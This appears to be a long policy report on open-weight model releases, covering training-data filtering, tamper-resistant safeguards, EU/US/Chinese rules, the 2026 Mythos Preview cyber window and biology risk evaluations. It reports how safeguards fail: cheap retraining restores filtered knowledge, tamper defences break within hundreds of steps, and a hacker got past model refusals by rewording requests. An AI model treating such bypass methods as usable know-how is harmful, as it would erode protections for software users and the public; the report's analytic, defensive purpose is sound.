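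Özcan and colleagues compare vetted downloads to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, two collections of medical and genetic data that approved researchers can use under security rules. Such systems can work for scientists, but a leaked model would have different effects from leaked data. One careless recipient could make a dangerous model available to everyone, and licence terms would not help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used its open-weight models for Chinese military purposes.

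The proposal also depends on thresholds that do not exist yet. Two American reports on biological misuse, which Özcan and colleagues describe, show how hard it will be to set them. The National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts, and concluded that they could not produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. The research organisation RAND focused on language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both found that an attacker still needed considerable expertise, but a regulator might see the first report as a reason to keep monitoring and the second as a reason for restrictions.

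Casper and colleagues discuss ways to publish a model that nobody can use without the developer. One is to publish most of the model's layers and run the rest on the developer's servers. In experiments on small models, however, attackers easily reconstructed small missing portions. This method is also slow, because the user's computer and the server must exchange data for every word the model writes. Another is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encoded, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times too few for GLM-5.3.

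### Giving defenders the weights first

Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview but kept the weights. An open-weight developer could send its weights to vetted defenders some months before publishing them. A bank or power company could then run the model on its own computers and train it on its own software without showing that software to a foreign supplier. But any recipient could leak the weights, as happened with Llama within a week of Meta sharing it with researchers. For most defenders, access through the developer's service would give nearly as much warning with less risk of a leak.

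A developer could also give defenders a stronger model than the one it publishes. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a way to get both versions from one training run. They added small modules to a language model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When the model trained on texts about one of these subjects, most of what it learned went into the matching module. Deleting the virology module removed much of the model's knowledge of virology and left its other knowledge nearly intact.

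Models with up to five billion parameters behaved much like models that had never been trained on the deleted subject. The method also produced five versions with the computing power needed for one. Roland and colleagues tested only a light attack, retraining the reduced models on about half a million tokens. They expect that an attacker with more data or computing power could recover part of the missing ability.

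Separating the knowledge can also make the full version worse. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method in which strict separation left the full version without real competence in the separated subject, biology. Looser separation helped, but the model still had a 30% compute penalty in biology, a measure of the training effort effectively lost. Vetted defenders would therefore receive a weaker model than ordinary training could have produced.

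### Removing dangerous material from training data

Data filtering, unlike refusal training, is meant to stop a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues first made a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on dangerous biology. A program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms, and a small language model then judged whether each one was about dangerous biology. The word search cleared more than 91% of documents in the main training phase, so few needed the second check, and the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second check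 and removed every document the search had found.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but about as well as guessing on one of two tests of dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 305 million tokens of scientific text and up to 10,000 training steps (small adjustments of the weights). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of safeguards.

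Filtering did not stop the models from using information that someone gave them, and they did well when a question came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. This weakness matters less if the information is easy to find, because a person who can find the paper can also read it. The experiment was also limited because it tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions and used models much weaker than those that worry governments.

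The computing for such an attack is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one of O'Brien's training runs at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part is finding suitable text. The collection they used contains only fairly harmless material, but it and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

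Later tests suggest that filtering has more effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from training data, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of only about 30.

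In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data and also trained the model to be worse at this unwanted subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that pushed the model to predict some of the removed documents badly. At about one billion parameters, the model needed retraining on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The larger amount is about 20 times the smaller, but only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. On tests of medical questions, some of the deficit remained after longer retraining.

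Filtering protects specialised biology models less well. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, trained protein models with up to three billion parameters on data that left out viral proteins. Filtering made the largest models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but not other proteins. Most of the decline was in predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none for the influenza family. Retraining the largest model on the missing sequences restored its ability to predict viral sequences. This took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre chip and cost $47 to $79. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker would not have to write them.

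Attackers may not even need to retrain such models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes an experiment with Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. A simple program that read the model's internal signals could predict the effects of mutations and how harmful a virus would be about as well as one that read a model trained on unfiltered data.

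Filtering training data may do little in cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can remove attack skills closely tied to defensive ones. GLM-5.3 probably learned much of its hacking ability from practice on long engineering tasks, so removing texts about hacking might not have prevented it. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, but outsiders can't easily check why because developers publish so little about how they filter.

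These studies measure how many tokens, training steps or dollars it takes to undo a filter, not how many months the filter would add to the preparation window. Retraining takes hours or days. Any longer delay would have to come from the time attackers need to collect good data and learn how to use it. That might take months for an amateur who wants a language model to explain unpublished laboratory methods, but very little time for a biologist retraining a protein model on public sequences.

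### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Developers can also train a finished model to resist tampering. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and train the model to withstand it. Others scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Unlike data filtering, these methods can be applied to an existing model, so they would be much cheaper if they worked.

Safeguards designed to survive hostile training have a poor record. Their inventors often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguards, they usually succeed within a few hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One reason is that the inventors train against a narrow set of attacks, and outsiders can use others. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and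 fluency.

Some safeguards also disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues retrained models protected by a scrambling method on unrelated text from Wikipedia, and the protection quickly failed. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard without knowing it. The filtered models did not recover any dangerous knowledge in the same test.

Combining methods helped against some attacks. Adding scrambling stopped filtered models from using dangerous information in a text they were given, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues also taught models false facts about dangerous biology. This did not reliably improve on filtering, and the models often scored higher on the tests afterwards, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the style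 of the questions.

Özcan and colleagues recommend more research on these methods and on encrypting weights so that only authorised users can modify them. This research is worth doing, but a company deciding on a release now should assume that a capable user will get past any safeguard added after training.

### Rules in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who makes models available in the EU, so it can cover a Chinese company that publishes weights on Hugging Face. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains that the Act exempts open-source models from most duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that do must evaluate them, reduce the risks and keep the models secure, whether or not they publish the weights.

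As adopted, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 fall below it, so the Commission may have to designate leading open-weight models based on their abilities.

De Gregorio's main criticism is that many of the duties make sense only while the developer controls the model. Protecting weights from theft, for example, is pointless once they are public. The final Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly addresses this. Özcan and colleagues report that it directs open-weight developers towards adding safeguards before release, documenting their models clearly and warning the people who build on them. The Act sets no capability level above which weights must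 stay private.

A June 2026 US executive order began a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. In August, The Next Web reported that the government was reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk and that the framework reportedly did not cover open-source models. If that is still so, a developer can publish weights without the voluntary review that an equally capable closed model might get. The government might still intervene, as it did when it suddenly banned Mythos in June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins can imagine a similar ban on open models that were developed in the United States or run on American servers, though it would not apply to copies elsewhere.

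China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models and deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, told reporters that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control over AI. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so its later delay of GLM-5.3 looks more like a company's choice than an established practice. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Beijing might restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests, which could lengthen the lag for reasons unrelated to safety.

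### Objections

Restricting open releases gives more power to whoever decides on them. Companies that sell closed models would face less competition, and governments could favour companies they like. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that approval under an arbitrary American review might depend as much on good relations with the administration as on safety. Özcan and colleagues concede that their system could leave most of the world without the most capable models. France's Mistral presents open weights partly as a way for countries to avoid depending on others for access. A delay of a few months with published criteria would do less harm than a permanent restriction, but officials can extend a temporary measure, and closed developers would have a commercial reason to ask them to.

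Delaying open releases would also hold back research. After DeepSeek published R1, independent scientists could study the internals of a near-frontier model, which a closed model's interface does not allow. Much of the evidence on tampering comes from experiments that need the weights. Vetted access would let established institutions continue this work, but students and researchers in poorer countries might find it harder to qualify. People who run models privately to protect medical records or legal documents would have to wait or send their data to a company. Filtering removes knowledge that biology students and doctors also use. Glarou and Jaggi's method made the model worse at biology questions as well as medical ones, though to a much smaller degree.

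The most serious objection is that a careful developer may achieve nothing by acting alone. Building safeguards into a model's weights, or withholding the weights, protects nobody if people can download an equivalent model without safeguards. Tests are an exception, because published results about one model can warn defenders about others that are nearly as capable.

Fairly few developers would have to cooperate at any one time. An agreement among Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek could have delayed all seven of their strong releases between April and November 2026, at least until another company caught up. A rule covering only American developers would have delayed none of them.

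## The cyber window of 2026: what defenders did with it

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale so that defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. This is the clearest case so far of a developer deliberately giving defenders time to prepare. By late May about 50 organisations had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. At the end of August an open-weight model came out that built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview did. But repairing software takes much longer than finding its flaws, and most organisations that run vulnerable systems were not among the 50.

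### What Anthropic reported in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was more worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its skill at finding them. In internal tests, the model could turn a flaw into an exploit primitive, such as the ability to read or overwrite part of a program's memory, and then combine several primitives into a complete attack. Anthropic calls it the first model to build sophisticated attacks of this kind by itself.

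Anthropic feared that criminals would use the next generation of models to attack banking, medical care, logistics, energy and transport, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It wanted software companies, security researchers, open-source maintainers and governments to find and patch flaws before such models became common. Toner had proposed using the lag in much the same way a year earlier.

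The company had a commercial interest in presenting its model as exceptional, and outsiders could not download it to check. But AISI tested it independently, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued progress on short hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Some people still doubted the jump, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, seemed about as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the benchmarks first used to compare the two models. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of them, which left little room for a better model to pull ahead. On harder benchmarks released later, such as ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits.

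### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's programmes

Anthropic gave the model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. The partners include Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. They search their own code for flaws and fix them. Because so many other organisations depend on this code, one repair can protect millions of people. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note that they suggested a coalition of this kind in May 2025 and named all three organisations as possible members.

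By 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, there were roughly 50 partners, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. The figure of more than 10,000 flaws is from the same date.

OpenAI let more defenders in but gave them different levels of access. Qualifying organisations could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with stronger hacking abilities. OpenAI called its approach "controlled acceleration". In June it started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help make open-source software more secure. In September it said it would widen access to GPT-6 Astra, with looser cyber safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

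With only 50 partners, a developer can check each one and has fewer accounts to watch for leaks or misuse. A broader programme reaches more of the software that needs repair, but it gives criminals more chances to pose as defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon criticise both companies for having no concrete plan to help the organisations that most need protection turn access into working defences.

### Mozilla's 423 fixes

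Mozilla has published an unusually detailed account of what it did with its early access. The work began before Mythos Preview was announced. According to Anthropic, its researchers used an earlier Claude model to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code and sent Mozilla 112 reports. While the researchers were still checking the first flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. Mozilla asked for all the findings without waiting for Anthropic to confirm each one, and fixed most of them in Firefox 148, released in February.

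*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the system Mozilla then built for the work. Mozilla's early experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms. The new system has the model write and run a test to trigger each suspected flaw, which weeds out most guesses. Mozilla ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file, and added steps to remove duplicates and track each flaw until a fix reached users. The system already found many serious flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could pay to use. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla only had to swap the model.

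Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026. The middle rows below are approximate because Mozilla described the 111 fixes not counted in the first and last rows as three roughly equal groups.

| How Mozilla learned of the flaw | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| The same system with other models | About 37 |
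| Fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs until it breaks) and other methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. If January 2026 was like the months before it, Mozilla fixed between 360 and 500 flaws in the 14 months to the end of March. It therefore fixed about as many in April alone, which is the comparison in CryptoSlate's headline, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

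Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 of Mozilla's 423 fixes in April, or 73%. That is an upper limit on what early access added, because Mozilla's system might have found some of the same flaws with Opus 4.6. Even without those 308, April would have had about 115 fixes, nearly twice as many as March. Part of the gain came from the system Mozilla built, and an organisation outside Glasswing could have built one like it.

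The number of fixes is a better measure of work done than of danger removed. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 as high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. One had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. But Firefox keeps web pages in a sandbox, separate from the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs several flaws to break out. Mozilla also judges severity by how the program crashes and assumes the worst, rather than building exploits to check whether a flaw is usable.

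Some of Firefox's defences held. In earlier years, researchers escaped the sandbox by tampering with objects that other parts of the browser rely on, and Mozilla responded by freezing those objects instead of fixing each case separately. In its logs, Mozilla saw the AI models try this attack many times and fail. A design change like this can stop a whole type of attack, including attempts by later models, whereas most of the 423 fixes each removed one flaw.

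More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes long working days over several months. It does not claim to have found everything. Mozilla planned to have the system check new code as developers added it, to catch more flaws before release.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A fix protects a user only after a developer writes it, the company releases it and somebody installs it. Until it is installed, it can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Security researchers call a publicly known flaw an N-day. The patch gap is the period when some devices still lack the fix.

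This comparison used to take experts weeks. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. The security company Mandiant analyzed 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that attackers had needed a month or more for 16 of them.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, measured how much faster Mythos Preview could do the work. They gave it security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs in web pages, and for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. It had the Firefox engine's source code but only the compiled files for Windows, which are much harder to read.

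| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes examined | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time or cost | The first in under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours | $15,700, or about $2,000 each |
| How long users wait for a fix | A median of 19 days from public fix to release | 7 days to reach 90% of a managed fleet, with a forced restart on day 11 |

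Generally available models did far worse. With their safeguards off, Opus 4.8 built two of the Firefox exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and none of them completed a Windows exploit.

The Firefox result overstates the threat somewhat. Xiao and colleagues tested the engine by itself, so the model did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. Real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the waiting times in the table are short by industry standards. Firefox updates itself in the background, while companies typically take weeks or months to fix flaws in their business software.

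Xiao and colleagues also found a problem for companies that use Microsoft's ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft bases these ratings on what human researchers can do. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be attacked, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. For one rated unlikely, the model built an exploit that took full control of the computer.

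Attackers have also become faster in practice. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and one in the program Marimo after less than ten hours. Neither case shows that the attackers had help from AI, but a company that installs updates once a month would have been exposed to both.

Mozilla responded by moving its smaller releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. In October, Epoch AI's $1,000 attacks, built with GLM-5.3, showed that this was still too slow. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, Epoch attacked the whole browser.

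A simple calculation shows why weekly releases do not close the gap. Suppose each fix becomes public at a random moment between two releases and reaches users in the next one. If releases are T days apart and an attacker needs e days to build the exploit, the chance that the exploit is ready before the update is:

(T − e) / T, or zero if e is larger than T

Epoch's attacks took 12 to 48 hours to build. With a release every seven days, the exploit is ready before the release containing the fix 93% of the time if it takes 12 hours and 71% of the time if it takes 48. With a release every day, the figures fall to 50% and zero. Real figures would be higher, because some fixes miss the next release and some users put off restarting the browser.

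Companies could also hide fixes until the update is ready, but this is difficult for open-source projects, which develop their code in public. iXBT reports that Epoch also suggested developers avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws into one attack.

Each of Epoch's attacks also needed an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. GLM-5.3 found this flaw from scratch each time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. If the flaw was already in the code in April, Mozilla missed it in its search with Mythos Preview.

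Installing updates faster also risks outages. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Companies test updates before installing them to avoid accidents like this, but each day of testing now gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw the update fixes.

### Organisations outside the programmes

Hospitals, water companies and port authorities gained from Glasswing mainly through their suppliers. If Apple or the Linux developers fixed a flaw, these organisations could install the update. They could not use Mythos Preview to check their own systems, and many could not have done much with it anyway. Ee and Kraprayoon call them trailing-edge organisations. They spend too little on security, rely on old equipment that is hard to change, and compete for specialists with banks that pay more. Until now, a shortage of skilled attackers has partly protected them.

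Industrial controllers, medical devices and internet-connected equipment are the hardest to fix. Some run on software that only the manufacturer can change, and others can stop for maintenance only at fixed times. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that security cameras, door controls and building ventilation systems are the worst affected, because their owners often don't know exactly what equipment they have and rarely update it. A fix that Glasswing's partners wrote in May could take years to reach such equipment.

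Small projects had difficulty too. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai said that its GLM models and several Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that 53 of them, about 2%, were public at the time. Z.ai was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects, as is normal, so the low share does not show that the projects had ignored the reports. But the projects still have to check and fix an average of nine flaws each, and few have anything like Mozilla's 100 contributors.

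Defenders without early access could still use the open-weight models that eventually closed the window. Axios reported that within days of GLM-5.2's release in June, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found it about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Hugging Face used it to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in that July. The networking company Cisco released its own open-weight models, Antares, for finding flaws in code.

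In The Next Web, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, while Papadatos, of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, considers this overstated. A hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face also has many engineers who work with AI models every day, so its success is weak evidence of what a hospital could do with the same download.

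### When the window closed

Adding the published lags to 7 April gives three possible closing dates:

| Lag | Projected close |
|---|---|
| 4 months (the short end of AISI's cyber range) | 7 August 2026 |
| 7 months (the long end) | 7 November 2026 |
| 8 months (CAISI's general estimate) | 7 December 2026 |

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, about two weeks after announcing the model. The window for building exploits therefore lasted about 143 days, which is near the short end of the range. A company that had planned for December would have been more than three months late.

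Z.ai said publicly that it delayed releasing the weights because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected, and it wanted time for safety tests with selected security partners. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI said this was, to the best of their knowledge, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

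Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's activity, but these do not come with the downloaded weights. The delay therefore added about 14 days to the window but did little to restrict the model afterwards.

On 17 August, before the weights were public, Greg Brockman, president of rival OpenAI, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that this alarm may have been exaggerated, since the two government institutes had found in July that Kimi K3 could not complete any exploits.

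Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of the tasks on Anthropic's harder internal benchmark, close to Mythos Preview's 6%. Kimi K3 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded in none. On 100 tasks, the difference between four and six successes could easily be due to chance.

By the end of August, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Open-weight models had probably not matched it at whole intrusions, even by early December. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated networks, while GLM-5.3 finished only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, might do better.

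Closed models had improved in the meantime. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, defenders with access to the newer closed models still had an advantage, but only over attackers who relied on open weights.

### What governments did

In the last full week of June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action, warning that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's cyber abilities away from attackers.

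The warning came eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement and nine weeks before the weights of GLM-5.3 were released, so an organisation that waited for it had less than half of the window left. Nine weeks is long enough to turn on automatic updates and disconnect forgotten equipment, but a hospital would struggle to choose, buy and install a new system in that time.

Other measures were narrower. The US Treasury urged large banks to test their systems before Mythos was generally available. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds medical research, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, with a simulated hospital to test them in. In the same month as the Five Eyes warning, the US government briefly banned worldwide access to Mythos, which could hinder defenders as much as attackers.

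Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to do far more. They propose an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Governments would first choose whom to help, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and with the software that many sectors share. They would then fund companies and national laboratories to turn AI models into tools that a water company, for example, could run, and to test these on simulated control systems. Finally, they would send engineers to install the tools. This last step is the most expensive, but most trailing-edge organisations could not use the tools without it.

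### Useful time or a moot restriction

Ee and Kraprayoon compare managed access to a quarantine, which gains time but does not cure anyone. They point to China, where strict Covid-19 controls worked for about two years. But many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. On this view, Glasswing was worthwhile, but its value depends on how much defenders repaired before August. It also had drawbacks, because restricting a model delays its benefits for everyone else, makes the developer's claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

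Uren thinks the restriction no longer matters. His main evidence is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks, using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was careless enough to edit his CV on the computer he was attacking from, and his instructions to the models were often vague. Uren argues that by June the hacker could have done the same with an open-weight model on his own machine. He concludes that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous models from criminals and work on securing computer systems instead.

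Uren is right that ordinary hacking did not require Mythos Preview and that withholding the model could not prevent it. But Anthropic was mainly trying to delay the automatic building of complete exploits against well-defended software, and the best open-weight model was far behind at this when he wrote in June.

His example also gives a reason for the restriction. The hacker told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around each one by rewording his request. Uren concludes that a model cannot tell a criminal from a legitimate tester without knowing more about the user. If he is right, and Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, it could not have relied on refusals to keep the hacker from using it. He might then have been able to build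 exploits with it almost five months before GLM-5.3, and before Mozilla had released most of its April fixes.

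## The biology window since 2025: what was done with the notice

The warnings about biology in 2025 were vaguer than the cybersecurity warning a year later, when testers could show that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological and chemical risk that July, but neither company had established that its model was dangerous enough to need these precautions. Defences also take longer to build in biology. The main American response, compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, will not take full effect until October 2027 and will cover only buyers who receive federal research money.

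### Two precautionary warnings

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a danger threshold or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new level, AI Safety Level 3, and applied it as a precaution. The company had ruled out the need for a higher level, and it might remove the protections if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

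The new filters screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mainly long chains of advice rather than single facts. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. If someone had stolen and published the weights, there would have been no warning time left.

*How to solve AI biosecurity* cites a trial in which people who used Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, and treats this result as the trigger for the safeguards. Anthropic's account is more cautious.

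OpenAI's "High" level means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it had no definitive evidence of this. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model across. This is the same worry that the ratchet effect raises about open-weight releases, applied to one company's own models. The tests gave mixed results:

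| Test | ChatGPT Agent's result |
|---|---|
| Solving practical problems in virology | No better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average person tested (40%) |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Best of the models, but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%) |
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | Better than four-fifths of the experts, but below their combined answers (80%) |
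| Ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature | Four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Designing new threats, with outside experts asking the questions | No significant help beyond existing resources |

OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They expected it to greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

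Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5* safety document gave the same reason for the same rating.

Some researchers think these warnings came late. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* reports that three models from 2024 all gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus in conversations with researchers. One was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released ten months before Anthropic's announcement. But such conversations can show only that the instructions are accurate, not that a reader could carry them out.

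Governments had no agreed way to turn these results into action. Several experts in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) complain that the field has produced many tests without first deciding how much risk is tolerable. A "High" rating obliged OpenAI to protect its own model but did not require anyone else to act.

### Whether open-weight models have caught up

An open-weight model may have come close to the "High" level within weeks. SecureBio, an outside tester, had found ChatGPT Agent roughly as good as o3 on biology tasks that do not depend on collecting many sources. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss, after hostile training, matched o3 on average across four SecureBio tests. These comparisons do not prove that gpt-oss equalled ChatGPT Agent, whose main advantage was finding and combining sources, and OpenAI still judged gpt-oss to be below High.

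By April 2026 the general evidence was stronger. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as High since its release eight months earlier.

Two months later, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions are weaker evidence, because CAISI measured how often and in how much detail it answered but did not check whether the answers were right.

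In July, UK AISI and CAISI published an assessment of Kimi K3 that covered hacking. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit published the following month, included knowledge useful for both research and misuse. It compared K3 with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of these was the strongest closed model at the time, so the audit cannot establish how far K3 trails that model in biology.

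Closed models have meanwhile improved. In April 2026 SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 on its Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical laboratory work. The newer version scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to have beaten them all. GPT-5.5 tended to withhold practical detail, which SecureBio thought probably made it less useful to novices, though experienced people might still find it useful. The testers could sometimes weaken its refusals by describing a harmless purpose.

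The warning that came with these models was also firmer. Teran reports that Anthropic and OpenAI put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in equivalent risk tiers, for models that could meaningfully help people with some technical background, though less than an expert in creating new catastrophic weapons could. Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

### The trial with 153 novices

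Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a laboratory whether beginners with a chatbot can do the work, which test scores don't show. Their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

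The models included Opus 4, o3 and, from 7 August, GPT-5, with their safety filters off. The trial therefore tested two of the models behind the 2025 warnings roughly as people could use an open-weight equivalent.

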